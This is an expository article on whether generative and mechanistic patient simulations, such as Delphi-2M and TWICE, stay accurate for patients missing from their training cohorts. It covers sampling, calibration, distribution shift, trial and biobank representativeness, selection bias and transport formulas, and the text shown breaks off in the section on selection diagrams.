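# Can patient simulations be trusted for populations missing from their training data?

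## How a simulated patient is produced, and what makes a population unseen

A patient-level simulation is a computer model that takes one person's data and generates a likely course for their future health, showing which illnesses they would develop and at what ages. Some versions also generate the course that would follow a treatment the person has not received. Developers hope to use these models to estimate risks, choose between treatments and run smaller clinical trials. Each model learns from particular people, such as research volunteers, trial participants or the patients of one hospital system, and those people differ from many of the patients for whom doctors would later use it.

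Delphi-2M illustrates the problem. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on the diagnoses of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about half a million people. Only 5.5% of the people invited to the cohort joined. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, compared participants with the general population. Participants were 94.6% white, and at ages 70 to 74 their death rate was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women. Of the nearly 500,000 participants who stated their ethnicity, 236 were Bangladeshi.

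Delphi-2M can generate futures for a 68-year-old Bangladeshi woman with diabetes in a poor district of London, just as it can for a retired white teacher in Devon. Each future lists diagnoses and the ages at which they occur, but the output includes no warning that the woman's futures are less reliable.

### Two families of simulation

Delphi-2M is a generative event model, which learns to predict the next entry in a health record and then does so repeatedly to produce a whole future. Such models are similar to the language models behind chatbots, with diagnoses in place of words. They contain no equations of physiology, so if smokers get more lung cancer in the simulated futures, it is because they did in the training data.

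The builders of a mechanistic simulator write equations for physiological processes, such as how glucose passes from the gut into the blood and how insulin removes it, and then fit the parameters of those equations to patients. The best-known example is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery. Its 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) are not copies of real individuals. The builders drew each one's parameters at random from distributions meant to describe people with the disease. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, they made the adults first and then created the younger patients by shifting the value for insulin sensitivity.

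Models built from equations are attractive for simulating unfamiliar patients because the basic processes they describe should be much the same in a hospital the builders never visited. Sadée, Testa and colleagues (2025) write in *Medical digital twins* that these mechanistic models hold up across cohorts where AI models often lose accuracy. That seems fair for the processes the equations cover, but a model can leave others out. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that early versions of the UVA/Padova simulator had no daily rhythm in insulin sensitivity, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Mechanistic models also have a training cohort, since their parameters come from real patients, and that cohort can be small. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* describes a later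 simulator, with exercise added, whose virtual population is based on data from 20 real patients.

Both families are called "digital twins", often loosely. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reserve the term for a virtual model that mirrors its physical counterpart, takes in new data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions, with information flowing both ways. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) found that only 18 of 149 studies of supposed human digital twins met this definition. The most common kind of study described a personalised model that nobody updated or used for a decision. Sadée and colleagues complain that authors rebrand ordinary disease models as twins to increase their impact. But there is also an established looser usage, in which a twin is any simulation tied to a particular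 patient. *Digital Twin Generators for Disease Modeling* (2024), from the company Unlearn.AI, uses the word for forecasts generated from a trial participant's first measurements. *Definitions and Characteristics of Patient Digital Twins Being Developed for Clinical Use* found that, among papers that define the term, only 42% mention real-time updating.

The strict sense matters for a patient unlike the training cohort because a model that keeps receiving her measurements may be able to correct a poor first prediction, at least for the variables being measured. A one-off forecast receives no new data that could correct it.

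### Drawing one future

Shmatko and colleagues describe the full sampling procedure for Delphi-2M. The person's record becomes a list of pairs, each made up of an event and the age in days at which it first appeared. The list also includes sex, weight band, smoking and drinking. From this list the model computes a rate for each of more than 1,200 diagnoses and for death. A rate is a chance per unit of time. At a rate of 0.02 a year, about 20 of 1,000 such people would have the event within a year.

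For each possible event, the program then draws a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with that event's rate. It picks the event with the shortest waiting time and adds it to the record at the age the patient would be after that wait. It then computes new rates from the longer record and repeats these steps until the patient dies or reaches a chosen age.

A shortcut gives the same result. *Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks with Structured Shrinkage Priors for Modelling Multimorbidity Trajectories* (2026) adds up all the rates and draws a single waiting time from the total. The event itself then follows from a second draw, in which each candidate's chance is its share of the total. Writing λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the rates and Λ for their sum:

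- the mean wait for the next event is 1/Λ
- event j comes first with probability λⱼ/Λ
- the chance of any event within t years is 1 − e^(−Λt)

These formulas hold only while the rates stay constant, which is a poor assumption over many healthy years because the person is still ageing. Delphi-2M's developers therefore added artificial "no event" entries to the records, one every five years on average, so that the model could recompute the rates during these periods.

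Suppose a man of 60 can have only two events, a heart attack at a rate of 0.02 a year and cancer at a rate of 0.03 a year. The total rate is 0.05 a year, so the mean wait for the first event is 20 years, and the probability that it is a heart attack is 0.4. The chance of at least one event within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. To simulate one future, the program draws two random numbers, say 0.7 and 0.3. The first gives a wait of −ln(0.7)/0.05, or 7.1 years. The second is below 0.4, so the man has a heart attack at 67.

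Suppose next that the model learned from healthy volunteers, whose heart attack rate is half the rate among people like this man. The model gives him a heart attack rate of 0.01 instead of the true 0.02. His total event rate falls to 0.04, the mean wait rises to 25 years, and the ten-year chance of any event drops from 39% to 33%. The chance that a heart attack comes first and within ten years falls more, from 16% to 8%. The same two random numbers now produce a cancer at nearly 69. The two simulated lives then diverge further, because every later rate depends on what is already in the record.

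Halving the rate, as in the example, is about right for deaths at ages 70 to 74 in UK Biobank but far too much for cancer. *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* reports overall incidence 10% below the population's, although lung, cervical, oesophageal and head and neck cancers were more than 30% below. No single correction factor would fix all of these gaps. Some of the gap does not become model error, because volunteers smoke less and a model that has smoking among its inputs already allows for that. The halving in the example represents the difference that remains after the model has accounted for its inputs.

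Each simulated future is a single random draw, so programs generate many and count how often an event occurs. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws 50 futures for each patient in intensive care and takes the share that contain the event as the patient's risk. If the true risk is 39%, an estimate from 50 draws has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, roughly the size of the error from the healthy volunteers. Using 5,000 draws would cut the standard error to under one point but would not change the error from the volunteers.

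Some models do not use explicit rates. TWICE, like the models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), generates entries that represent stretches of time, and each one moves the simulated clock forward. A simulated future can reach its length limit before the question has an answer, and Lyu and colleagues exclude such futures from the count. They found that the futures that finish within the limit belong disproportionately to patients who die or go home soon, so the length limit affects the estimated risk.

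All generative event models predict the next entry in a patient's record, which is not always the next thing to happen in the patient's body. *Medical world models* (2026) describes the recorded future as "not purely biological". Recorded diagnoses also depend on who gets examined and whose files reach the database. UK Biobank lacked hospital data for some people and periods, and Delphi-2M learned this pattern of missing data. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates ten times higher on average in people whose history already includes another hospital entry. Part of that difference reflects real illness, and part reflects how British data were collected, which may not hold elsewhere.

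### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

Researchers judge risk predictions on discrimination and calibration, and training on a healthy cohort can worsen one without harming the other. Discrimination is the chance that a model ranks a person who has the event above one who does not. The usual measure is the AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. For example, about 10% of the people given a risk of 10% should have the event.

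If the model predicts half the true heart attack rate for everyone, the AUC doesn't change, because patients stay in the same order. Two men with true rates of 0.02 and 0.04 a year have ten-year risks of 18% and 33%, counting heart attacks alone, but the model gives them 9.5% and 18%. If doctors offer a preventive drug from a risk of 10% upwards, the first man goes without it. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, an audit of models for heart and artery disease, makes the same point about its field, where treatment depends on risk thresholds that ranking alone cannot supply. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, advises against clinical use of a model with a high AUC, poor calibration and no net benefit.

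In practice, too, models with similar discrimination can differ in calibration. On patients from its own health system, TWICE matched the best conventional model in discrimination (a mean AUROC of 0.836 against 0.834), but its average calibration error was more than twice as large. Some developers report both measures. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) found that predicted and observed frequencies were close for eight kinds of hospital event over seven days. If a test on a new population reports only an AUC, it will not reveal the calibration error that a healthier training cohort would cause.

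### Forecasts and treatment simulations

The simulations described so far are forecasts, which predict what will happen under the care the patient is likely to receive. A treatment simulation predicts what would happen if a stated treatment were given. Moving from one to the other appears to take only a small mechanical change. TWICE writes a drug order into the record and lets the model continue from there. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, likewise append entries for a medication such as a statin to a person's sequence in their model, HealthFormer.

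Claiming that a model can simulate a treatment is much stronger than claiming that it can forecast what happens to a patient. Hospital records reflect both which patients receive a drug and what the drug does, and a model can easily learn the first instead of the second. Lyu and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors start them when a patient's pressure is low and not recovering, so a model may predict lower pressure after a vasopressor order. That prediction can be accurate as a forecast even though it gets the drug's effect backwards. This error, called confounding by indication, is reading a treatment as a sign of the illness it was given for rather than as a cause of change.

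Reviews of the field keep the two tasks separate for this reason. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forecasting from estimating alternative courses, and *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such capabilities as interchangeable. Delphi-2M's developers also caution against reading the dependencies it learned as causes that doctors could act on.

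The gap is wider for an unfamiliar population. A forecast needs people like the patient in the training data, while a treatment simulation needs both similar people who received the treatment and similar people who did not. Feng and colleagues mention a hospital protocol under which every patient with a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney failure) above 3.0 receives dialysis. The hospital's records may include thousands of these patients but no evidence about how they fare without dialysis.

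### What "unseen" can mean

When a model does worse in a new population, the drop alone does not show why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for dividing the drop among its causes, and its distinctions between those causes apply directly to simulated patients.

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of patient characteristics changes but the relation between those characteristics and the outcome stays the same. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of UK Biobank participants smoked, compared with 22% in a national survey. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* reports that 4.4% of participants described their health as poor, compared with 9.3% of the population eligible to join. If smoking is equally harmful in both groups, a model that includes smoking as an input can still estimate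 each smoker's risk correctly. But its average accuracy may fall, because the new population may have a larger share of patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Under concept shift, the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome changes, so patients who look similar to the model fare differently. Prostate cancer is probably an example. Its recorded incidence was higher in UK Biobank than nationally at every age that Fry and colleagues examined, although the participants were healthier in most other ways. A plausible reason is that health-conscious men more often have the PSA blood test, which finds cancers that would otherwise go unrecorded. If so, two men with identical inputs would have different chances of a diagnosis if one was more likely to be tested and the model had no data on testing. Adding PSA testing to the inputs would turn much of the concept shift into covariate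 shift, so the type of shift depends partly on which inputs the model includes.

Overlap is lacking when some kinds of patient in the target population rarely or never occur in the training cohort. UK Biobank has so little follow-up beyond age 80 that Delphi-2M's developers say the model does not reliably cover those years. Cai and colleagues observe that researchers can check whether the relation between characteristics and outcome has changed only for kinds of patient found in both populations. For the others there is nothing to compare, and new data may be the only remedy.

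The phrase "generalises to unseen populations" can refer to new kinds of patients or to familiar kinds of patients in a new place. The tests of Delphi-2M, TWICE and HealthFormer are of the second sort. Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M on "unseen cohorts" from Danish registries, but only for people aged 50 to 80, to match UK Biobank. TWICE was trained on data from a Massachusetts health system, and one of the two outside databases used to test it comes from another hospital in Boston. HealthFormer's "independent populations" are four other research datasets. These tests are worthwhile because coding, testing habits and treatment vary from place to place. But a new dataset may not include new kinds of patients, and the Danish test provides no evidence about people aged 90.

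In the other situation, the training data contain no patients of this kind, or almost none, and this can be hard to notice. Delphi-2M does not take ethnicity or deprivation as inputs, so it represents the Bangladeshi woman in London as a 68-year-old woman with diabetes in one of three weight bands. The training data hold many women who fit that description. If Bangladeshi women with her profile develop heart disease at a different rate from white women, the difference will act as concept shift, and comparing her inputs with the training data will not reveal it. TWICE does take race and ethnicity as inputs, so the same comparison could at least show that patients like her are rare in its training data.

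## Surveys of who is in the training data

Patients like the Bangladeshi woman in London are scarce in UK Biobank, a volunteer cohort, but developers also use training data from drug trials, genetic datasets and hospital records. Researchers have counted the people in each source, and a group that is nearly absent from one can be common in another.

### Drug trials

Randomised trials are the best data for learning a drug's effect because they assign treatment by chance. The FDA publishes a breakdown of the participants for each new drug. According to its *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*, about 26,000 people took part in the main trials behind the 46 drugs it approved that year. For the median drug, 3% of participants were Black, compared with 13.5% of Americans. Adding up the figures for the individual drugs gives a higher Black share, roughly 10%, but four products supplied three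 quarters of all the participants (a painkiller, a gonorrhoea treatment, a cholesterol drug and an antibody that protects infants from a respiratory virus). Among the 1,322 participants for nerandomilast, a drug for scarring of the lungs, the Black share rounds to zero, so a simulation trained on them would have almost no Black patients to learn from.

Racial labels also don't show where people live. Black people made up 55% of the participants for the gonorrhoea drug, but only 19% of all participants were in the United States, so most of the Black participants must have lived elsewhere. The US share of participants across all drugs may be falling. The FDA's *2020 Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report* put it at 54%, while the 2025 figures add up to about 34%, although some of that drop could come from a different mix of diseases. *Race and trial region changes in cancer clinical trials* (Hirano,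 Hanada and Maeda, 2026) counted 23,539 participants in the cancer trials behind US approvals from 2013 to 2024. The Asian share rose from 9.3% to 21.4%, and the Black share never exceeded 3.3%. Only 54% of the eligible approvals had usable data on race and region, so the true figures could differ.

*Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2025) compared trials behind approvals from 2017 to 2023 with the US census. Only 20 of the 341 trials (6%) had enough Asian, Black, Hispanic and white participants. Black representation declined after 2019, and Hispanic representation declined from 2017. The census is a poor benchmark for diseases that are more common in some groups, such as a throat cancer for which 98% of the trial participants for one 2025 drug were Asian. The test was lenient towards small trials, because it counted a group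 as represented unless its shortfall was statistically significant. Location seems to explain much of the gap, since the average Black share was 17.7% in trials that recruited only in the United States.

The figures for women are less consistent. Peters, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Innovative design and modelling to improve sex and gender analysis*, report that women were about 40% of participants in phase 1 to 3 trials between 2016 and 2019. The FDA's figure for the drugs it approved in 2020 was higher, at 56%, probably partly because it leaves out most early-phase trials. The gap is clearer for pregnant women, since only 1.1% of UK trials are open to them. The Innovative Health Initiative's *The patients missing from clinical research* attributes part of the older shortage of women to researchers excluding all women of childbearing age for fear of harming unborn children.

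Publicly funded research looks quite different. The NIH (2026), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, counted 11 million participants in the 2025 fiscal year. Women were 57.8% of them, and Black people were 14.0% of those at American sites, where race was unknown for a fifth of participants. But only 720,577 of the 11 million were in the large late-stage trials that compare treatments. The other studies may help a developer build a forecast, but most would be of little use for simulating a drug's effect.

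### Patients too old or too ill for a trial

Most patients with a common disease could not enter a typical trial of a treatment for it. He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, collected 50 studies that applied the entry criteria of 305 trials to groups of real patients. The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of the patients. Some of the patient groups were a poor match for the treatment, and the average exclusion rate was 59.9% where the reviewers judged the risk of bias to be low. Most of the studies also checked only some of the criteria, which lowers the estimates. Newer trials did not clearly exclude fewer patients than older ones.

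In *Representation of people with comorbidity and multimorbidity in clinical trials*, Hanlon, Hannigan and colleagues (2019) looked instead at people who were enrolled in trials. They compared 122,969 participants in 116 industry trials with patients in a Welsh database of 2.3 million people, adjusting for age and sex. The participants had about half as many other illnesses as the patients in the database. In the table, the exclusion rates come from He and colleagues and the illness counts from Hanlon and colleagues.

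| Condition | Patients the median trial would exclude | Other illnesses per trial participant | Other illnesses per patient in Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 83.0% | 0.50 | 1.91 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 81.7% | 0.79 | 2.95 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 84.3% | 1.46 | 2.76 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 84.0% | 1.14 | 2.07 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 34.9% | 1.08 | 2.22 |

Atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm, has by far the loosest entry criteria in the table, yet its trial participants still had half as many other illnesses as the Welsh patients. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different trials, but it suggests that written criteria only partly determine who takes part. Doctors also decide whom to invite, and ill people may decline.

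Some differences between trial participants and ordinary patients do not show up in a simulation's usual inputs. *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* compared hospital admissions and deaths in routine Welsh care with serious adverse events in trials. For 12 of 21 conditions, trial participants had fewer events than patients of the same age and sex with the same disease. A model trained on those participants, with only age, sex and main diagnosis as inputs, would therefore underestimate the risks of ordinary patients.

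Patients with several illnesses are often underrepresented but not absent. In trials for osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 40% to 60% of participants had at least three conditions, so a model trained on those trials would have some data on such patients. Coverage is worse for Alzheimer's disease. *Multimorbidity in dementia* describes a simulation that applied the entry criteria for two antibody drugs to 237 people with early disease from a population cohort. Only 5% qualified for the aducanumab trials and 8% for the lecanemab trials. A treatment simulation built on either set of trials would have to extrapolate for more than 90% of these people.

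Some eligibility criteria exclude whole groups from trials. Of 161 studies in *Exclusion criteria in clinical trials of treatments for neuropathic pain*, 86% excluded people with other medical conditions and 71% set age limits. *How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability?* covers trials registered from 2022 to 2024. Of the cancer trials, 28.6% excluded people who might lack the capacity to consent, without assessing that capacity.

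### Volunteer biobanks and genetic data

Biobanks have no such lists of criteria, but they include only people who accept an invitation. People who volunteer for research tend to be healthier and better off than those who don't, a pattern called healthy volunteer bias. Fry and colleagues found that 8.3% of invited people in the least deprived areas joined UK Biobank, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived. Among women aged 45 to 54, 2.4% of UK Biobank participants reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.3% in a national survey.

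How much UK Biobank over-represents white people depends on the comparison group. Its participants were 94.6% white, compared with 91.3% of the whole population of that age in the 2011 census. But the assessment centres were mostly in cities, and 88.8% of the people who lived near enough to be invited were white.

Newer biobanks have tried to be more representative. Our Future Health, a British programme that aims for 5 million participants, recruits in shopping centres, supermarket car parks and mobile clinics. Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues report in *Realising the full potential of Our Future Health through data linkage* that it holds data on more than 1.7 million people, about 10% of them from non-white ethnic minorities. That is still below these groups' share of the population, but it amounts to some 170,000 people, enough for a model to learn a good deal from. They all chose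 to join, however, so healthy volunteer bias can still operate within each ethnic group.

Genetic datasets are more skewed than trials or biobanks. Fatumo, Chikowore and colleagues (2022), in *A roadmap to increase diversity in genomic studies*, estimate that about 86% of genomic research is in people of European ancestry. Zaaijer and Groen give an example of what such data can miss. One variant of CYP3A4, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down many common drugs, occurs in 76.5% of people with African ancestry and 2.78% of people with European ancestry. A trial with 1,000 participants of European ancestry would include about 28 carriers, too few to measure a modest difference in how they respond. This also disadvantages European patients who carry the variant, which is one reason to regard race as a rough proxy for the biological difference that matters.

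### Hospital records and the cohorts behind digital twins

Patients don't have to volunteer to appear in medical records, so records can cover a population much better than data from volunteers can. The Welsh database that Hanlon and colleagues used draws on general practices with 70% of the country's three million people, and it matches the national population on age, sex and deprivation. American developers more often have records from a single health system. *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) examined studies of software for reading medical images. Of the 56 studies with an identifiable American cohort, 40 used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients. TWICE was also trained on data from Massachusetts.

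Demographic counts for digital twins as a class are hard to find. Peters and colleagues write that developers often train them on predominantly white, male and affluent populations, but give no figures. That description fits Delphi-2M on race and wealth but not on sex, since 54.6% of UK Biobank participants are women. In some specialties, small samples may be the bigger problem. Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos (2025) reviewed models of memory and thinking in *Digital Twin Cognition* and report a median sample size of 127 for the field. They write that most claims of 85% to 95% accuracy come from small, homogeneous cohorts, and estimate that accuracy in ordinary clinics is 10% to 15% lower. That estimate is a judgement about the field rather than the result of testing particular models.

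### Errors that enrolment figures miss

Even a cohort with the right mix of people can give a misleading picture of them, because it leaves out anyone who died before recruitment. UK Biobank, for example, recruited people aged 40 to 69. Suppose 1,000 men have a heart attack at 50 and 300 of them die within a year. A cohort that recruits men at 60 can include only the other 700, so its records show no deaths before 60 among men who had a heart attack at 50. A model trained on those records would simulate far too mild a course for a man of 50 who has just had a heart attack. Survival also selects for traits that nobody measured. Smokers who reach 69 in good enough health to volunteer are probably hardier than average, so smoking can look less harmful in old age than it is.

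Poor access to care also distorts records by delaying diagnosis. Suppose two women develop diabetes at 55. One has a blood test every year and is diagnosed at 56. The other has no regular doctor and is diagnosed at 63, in an emergency department, when her kidneys are already failing. Her record shows eight apparently healthy years after the disease began. A model trained on many such records would underestimate how common diabetes is among people like her and overestimate how quickly it progresses. The Welsh figures have a similar problem because Hanlon and colleagues identified other illnesses from prescriptions, so they missed those that were untreated.

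Measuring instruments can also be less accurate for some groups. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment affects the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. At one Michigan hospital, when the device showed an acceptable 92% to 96%, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Across a larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of hidden oxygen shortage in 28.5% of Black and 17.2% of white patients with COVID-19.

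A simulation of intensive care takes pulse oximeter readings as inputs, so a Black patient and a white patient who both show 94% look the same to the model on this measure, although their chances of being short of oxygen differ. Enrolling more Black patients would not remove the oximeter's error, but it could help the model learn what a reading of 94% implies for them, though only if the inputs include race or, better, skin tone.

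Groups also receive different care for the same illness. Hanlon and colleagues note that doctors are less likely to prescribe recommended drugs to people with several conditions, and Peters and colleagues cite under-prescription of pain drugs to women. A forecast trained on such patients reflects the weaker treatment and will be wrong for a clinic that treats them properly. Care in trials, by contrast, may be unusually good. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (Ross, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of two drugs for opioid addiction that paid participants and followed them closely. In that trial, 72% of patients assigned to extended-release naltrexone started it, compared with 47% in another trial. For buprenorphine-naloxone, the figures were 94% and 73%.

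### Why a larger cohort does not solve the problem

A larger sample reduces random error but not selection error. In UK Biobank, 4.4% of participants report poor health, compared with 9.3% of the eligible population, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. With nearly half a million answers, the standard error is about 0.03 points, so the estimate looks extremely precise. A random sample of 35 people from the eligible population would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so for this one question, half a million volunteers are about as informative as 35 people chosen at random.

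*Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes a case of this "big data paradox". In early 2021 a survey of American Facebook users collected 250,000 responses a week and overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure.

Selection can distort averages, and it can also distort or even reverse relationships between variables. Suppose 10% of people in their fifties and 15% of people in their sixties are in poor health. Among those in poor health, 3% of each age group join a cohort. Among the healthy, 5% of the younger group join, compared with 10% of the older group, who have retired and have time. In the cohort, 6.3% of the younger participants are then in poor health but only 5.0% of the older ones, so people appear to get healthier with age. This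 happens even though every participant answered accurately, because joining depended on age and health together.

*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* compared 21 associations in the UK Biobank cohort with the same associations in census records of people eligible to join, and all 21 differed. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were half a point less likely. People in poor health were 50 points less likely than others to have a job according to the census, compared with 30 points in UK Biobank.

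The team then gave each participant a weight, larger for the kinds of people who rarely joined. On average, this removed 87% of the error in associations between yes-or-no variables. The weights also changed results that the team could not check against the census. The death rate of physically inactive participants was 1.34 times that of the most active before weighting and 2.03 times after, so the excess risk tripled. Most other links between lifestyle and death barely changed, in line with an earlier study that had weighted the cohort to a health survey.

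Weighting reduces precision because a few people represent many. The weighted cohort provides about as much information as a representative sample 32% of its size. The weights also depend on the variables that the cohort and the census share, which were mostly social and demographic. Straub and colleagues warn that such weights may leave genetic results biased, since genes can influence who takes part.

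### Whether representativeness matters

Many epidemiologists think a cohort doesn't have to be representative to show how exposures relate to disease. Fry and colleagues documented the gaps in UK Biobank but concluded that its findings on these relationships may still apply widely. Tobacco smoke, for example, damages a volunteer's lungs in much the same way as anyone else's. Some of the most important early evidence on smoking and lung cancer came from a cohort of British doctors, who were not typical of the country's population.

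The argument is sound for some relations, and Chiolero's account helps identify them. Joining the cohort must not depend on the exposure and the outcome together, as it did with age and health. Volunteers must also not differ from everyone else in characteristics that change the size of the effect, called effect modifiers. If a drug helps people with healthy kidneys more than people with damaged ones, a cohort with few people whose kidneys are damaged will exaggerate the drug's average benefit, even if the estimate is right for the people in it. Basic physiology, such as the way insulin lowers glucose, often meets both conditions, at least for the direction of the effect, but relations that run through work, income or access to doctors often fail at least one.

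The evidence fits this division fairly well. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites a comparison between UK Biobank and 18 cohorts with ordinary response rates. Risk factors pointed in the same direction in both, but the size of the associations differed. That is more reassuring for a scientist who wants to know whether inactivity is harmful than for someone building a simulation, which has to produce a rate for every event. How common a disease is in a given group is a descriptive question, which the defence of unrepresentative cohorts was never meant to cover. A model could learn every causal direction correctly from UK Biobank and still underestimate a poor Glasgow man's risk of dying.

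Testing whether a model's predictions are accurate for a group requires comparing them with what happened to people in that group. A low count of participants from the group does not show that the predictions are wrong, because the model may have learned a relation that holds equally well for people who were rare in its training data.

Even a representative cohort may include too few people from small groups for a model to make accurate predictions about them. If UK Biobank had matched the ethnic mix of the 2011 census, it would have included about 1,640 Bangladeshi participants instead of 236. If five in 1,000 of them had a heart attack each year, a model would have had only about eight cases a year to learn from. Deliberately recruiting more people from small groups than their share of the population would serve those groups better than matching the population exactly.

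## Theory: what data on one population can say about another

Counting who is missing from a training cohort is not enough to tell whether a model will be wrong about them. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when a finding from one population holds in another, mostly by studying randomised trials. Their conditions also apply to simulations, because simulating a treatment means using what happened to one group of people to predict what would happen to another.

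### The transport formula

Suppose a drug lowers the chance of a stroke within five years by 10 percentage points in people under 65 and by 4 points in people aged 65 to 80. In the trial that found this, 80% of participants were under 65, so the average benefit was 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4, or 8.8 points. At a clinic where 30% of patients are under 65 and 70% are 65 to 80, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4, or 5.8 points. The drug benefits a 60-year-old equally in both places, and the averages differ only because the clinic's patients are older.

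This calculation is an instance of the transport formula. It takes the outcome expected for each kind of patient in the source data and averages it over the mix of patients in the target population:

mean outcome in the target under treatment a = Σₓ E[Y | X = x, A = a, source] × P(X = x | target)

Y is the outcome, A is the treatment and X is the set of measured characteristics, which in the example is just the age group. The sum runs over every kind of patient. The effect is the difference between the results for two treatments.

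In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) derive the formula from potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each treatment, whether or not they receive it. They consider the usual situation, in which researchers have full data from a trial but know only the characteristics of the target patients. Researchers can apply the formula by weighting trial participants so that they resemble the target population, or by fitting a model of the outcome to the trial data, running it on the target patients and averaging the predictions.

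A treatment simulation is an elaborate version of that outcome model. When a doctor runs it for one patient, errors that would cancel out in an average across a clinic remain in the prediction. Its accuracy therefore depends on what the training data contain about similar patients.

### Exchangeability and overlap

Dahabreh and colleagues list five conditions under which the formula gives the right answer. Three concern the trial. Treated and untreated participants must be comparable, every kind of participant must have had a chance of receiving each treatment, and taking part must not change outcomes except through the treatment. Randomisation ensures the first two. The third can fail in trials like the one Ross and colleagues described, which paid participants with opioid addiction and followed them closely. Without randomisation, developers of a simulation trained on hospital records have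 to assume all three.

The remaining two conditions link the populations. Exchangeability requires that source and target patients with the same measured characteristics would have the same average outcome under the same treatment. It fails if, say, trial participants have more help at home than other patients of the same age, help at home affects recovery, and nobody recorded it. Overlap requires that every kind of patient in the target population also occurs in the source.

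Researchers can partly check overlap by comparing the characteristics of the two groups, but this quickly gets harder as the number of characteristics grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of patient, more than a trial with 1,000 participants could include. In *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*, Zou, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) add that overlap can hold in principle, because any kind of patient could have joined the trial, even when no patients of some kinds did. The trial they study had 150 participants.

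Exchangeability is a bigger problem, and Dahabreh and colleagues call it a strong and untestable assumption, since it can't be checked using only the trial's outcomes and the target population's characteristics. Outcomes from the target population allow a partial test. If a model predicts that 12% of untreated patients there will have a stroke and 20% do, the populations differ in some way the model doesn't account for. A good match would be reassuring about the predictions for untreated patients, but it wouldn't show whether the drug works equally well in both populations.

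Meeting one of these conditions can also make the other harder to meet. Measuring more characteristics makes exchangeability more believable, because fewer differences remain hidden, but it makes overlap less likely, because it divides patients into more kinds. Developers make this trade-off, knowingly or not, when they add hundreds of inputs to a simulation.

A trial's entry criteria also affect which populations its results apply to. If it recruited only in certain regions, its results may still apply elsewhere, provided that location makes no difference once patients' other characteristics are known. If it excluded everyone over 80, age almost certainly makes a difference, and Dahabreh and colleagues conclude that the target population must then exclude people over 80 too.

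Regulators and drug companies therefore have reason to treat transported results cautiously. In *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) describe an analysis that transported a trial's result to American patients with early-stage disease. The gain in two-year event-free survival was 13 points in the trial and 10 points after transport. They class the analysis as exploratory because the researchers did it after the fact, and they would accept even a pre-planned version only as supporting evidence. They also point out that AI-generated control patients must meet the same requirement of exchangeability as the data used to train the generator.

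### Selection diagrams

To decide which characteristics belong in the formula, a researcher must know why the two populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduced selection diagrams to make that knowledge explicit. A selection diagram starts as an ordinary causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The researcher then adds a square pointing at each variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. If a variable has no square, the researcher is assuming that whatever determines it works the same way in both.

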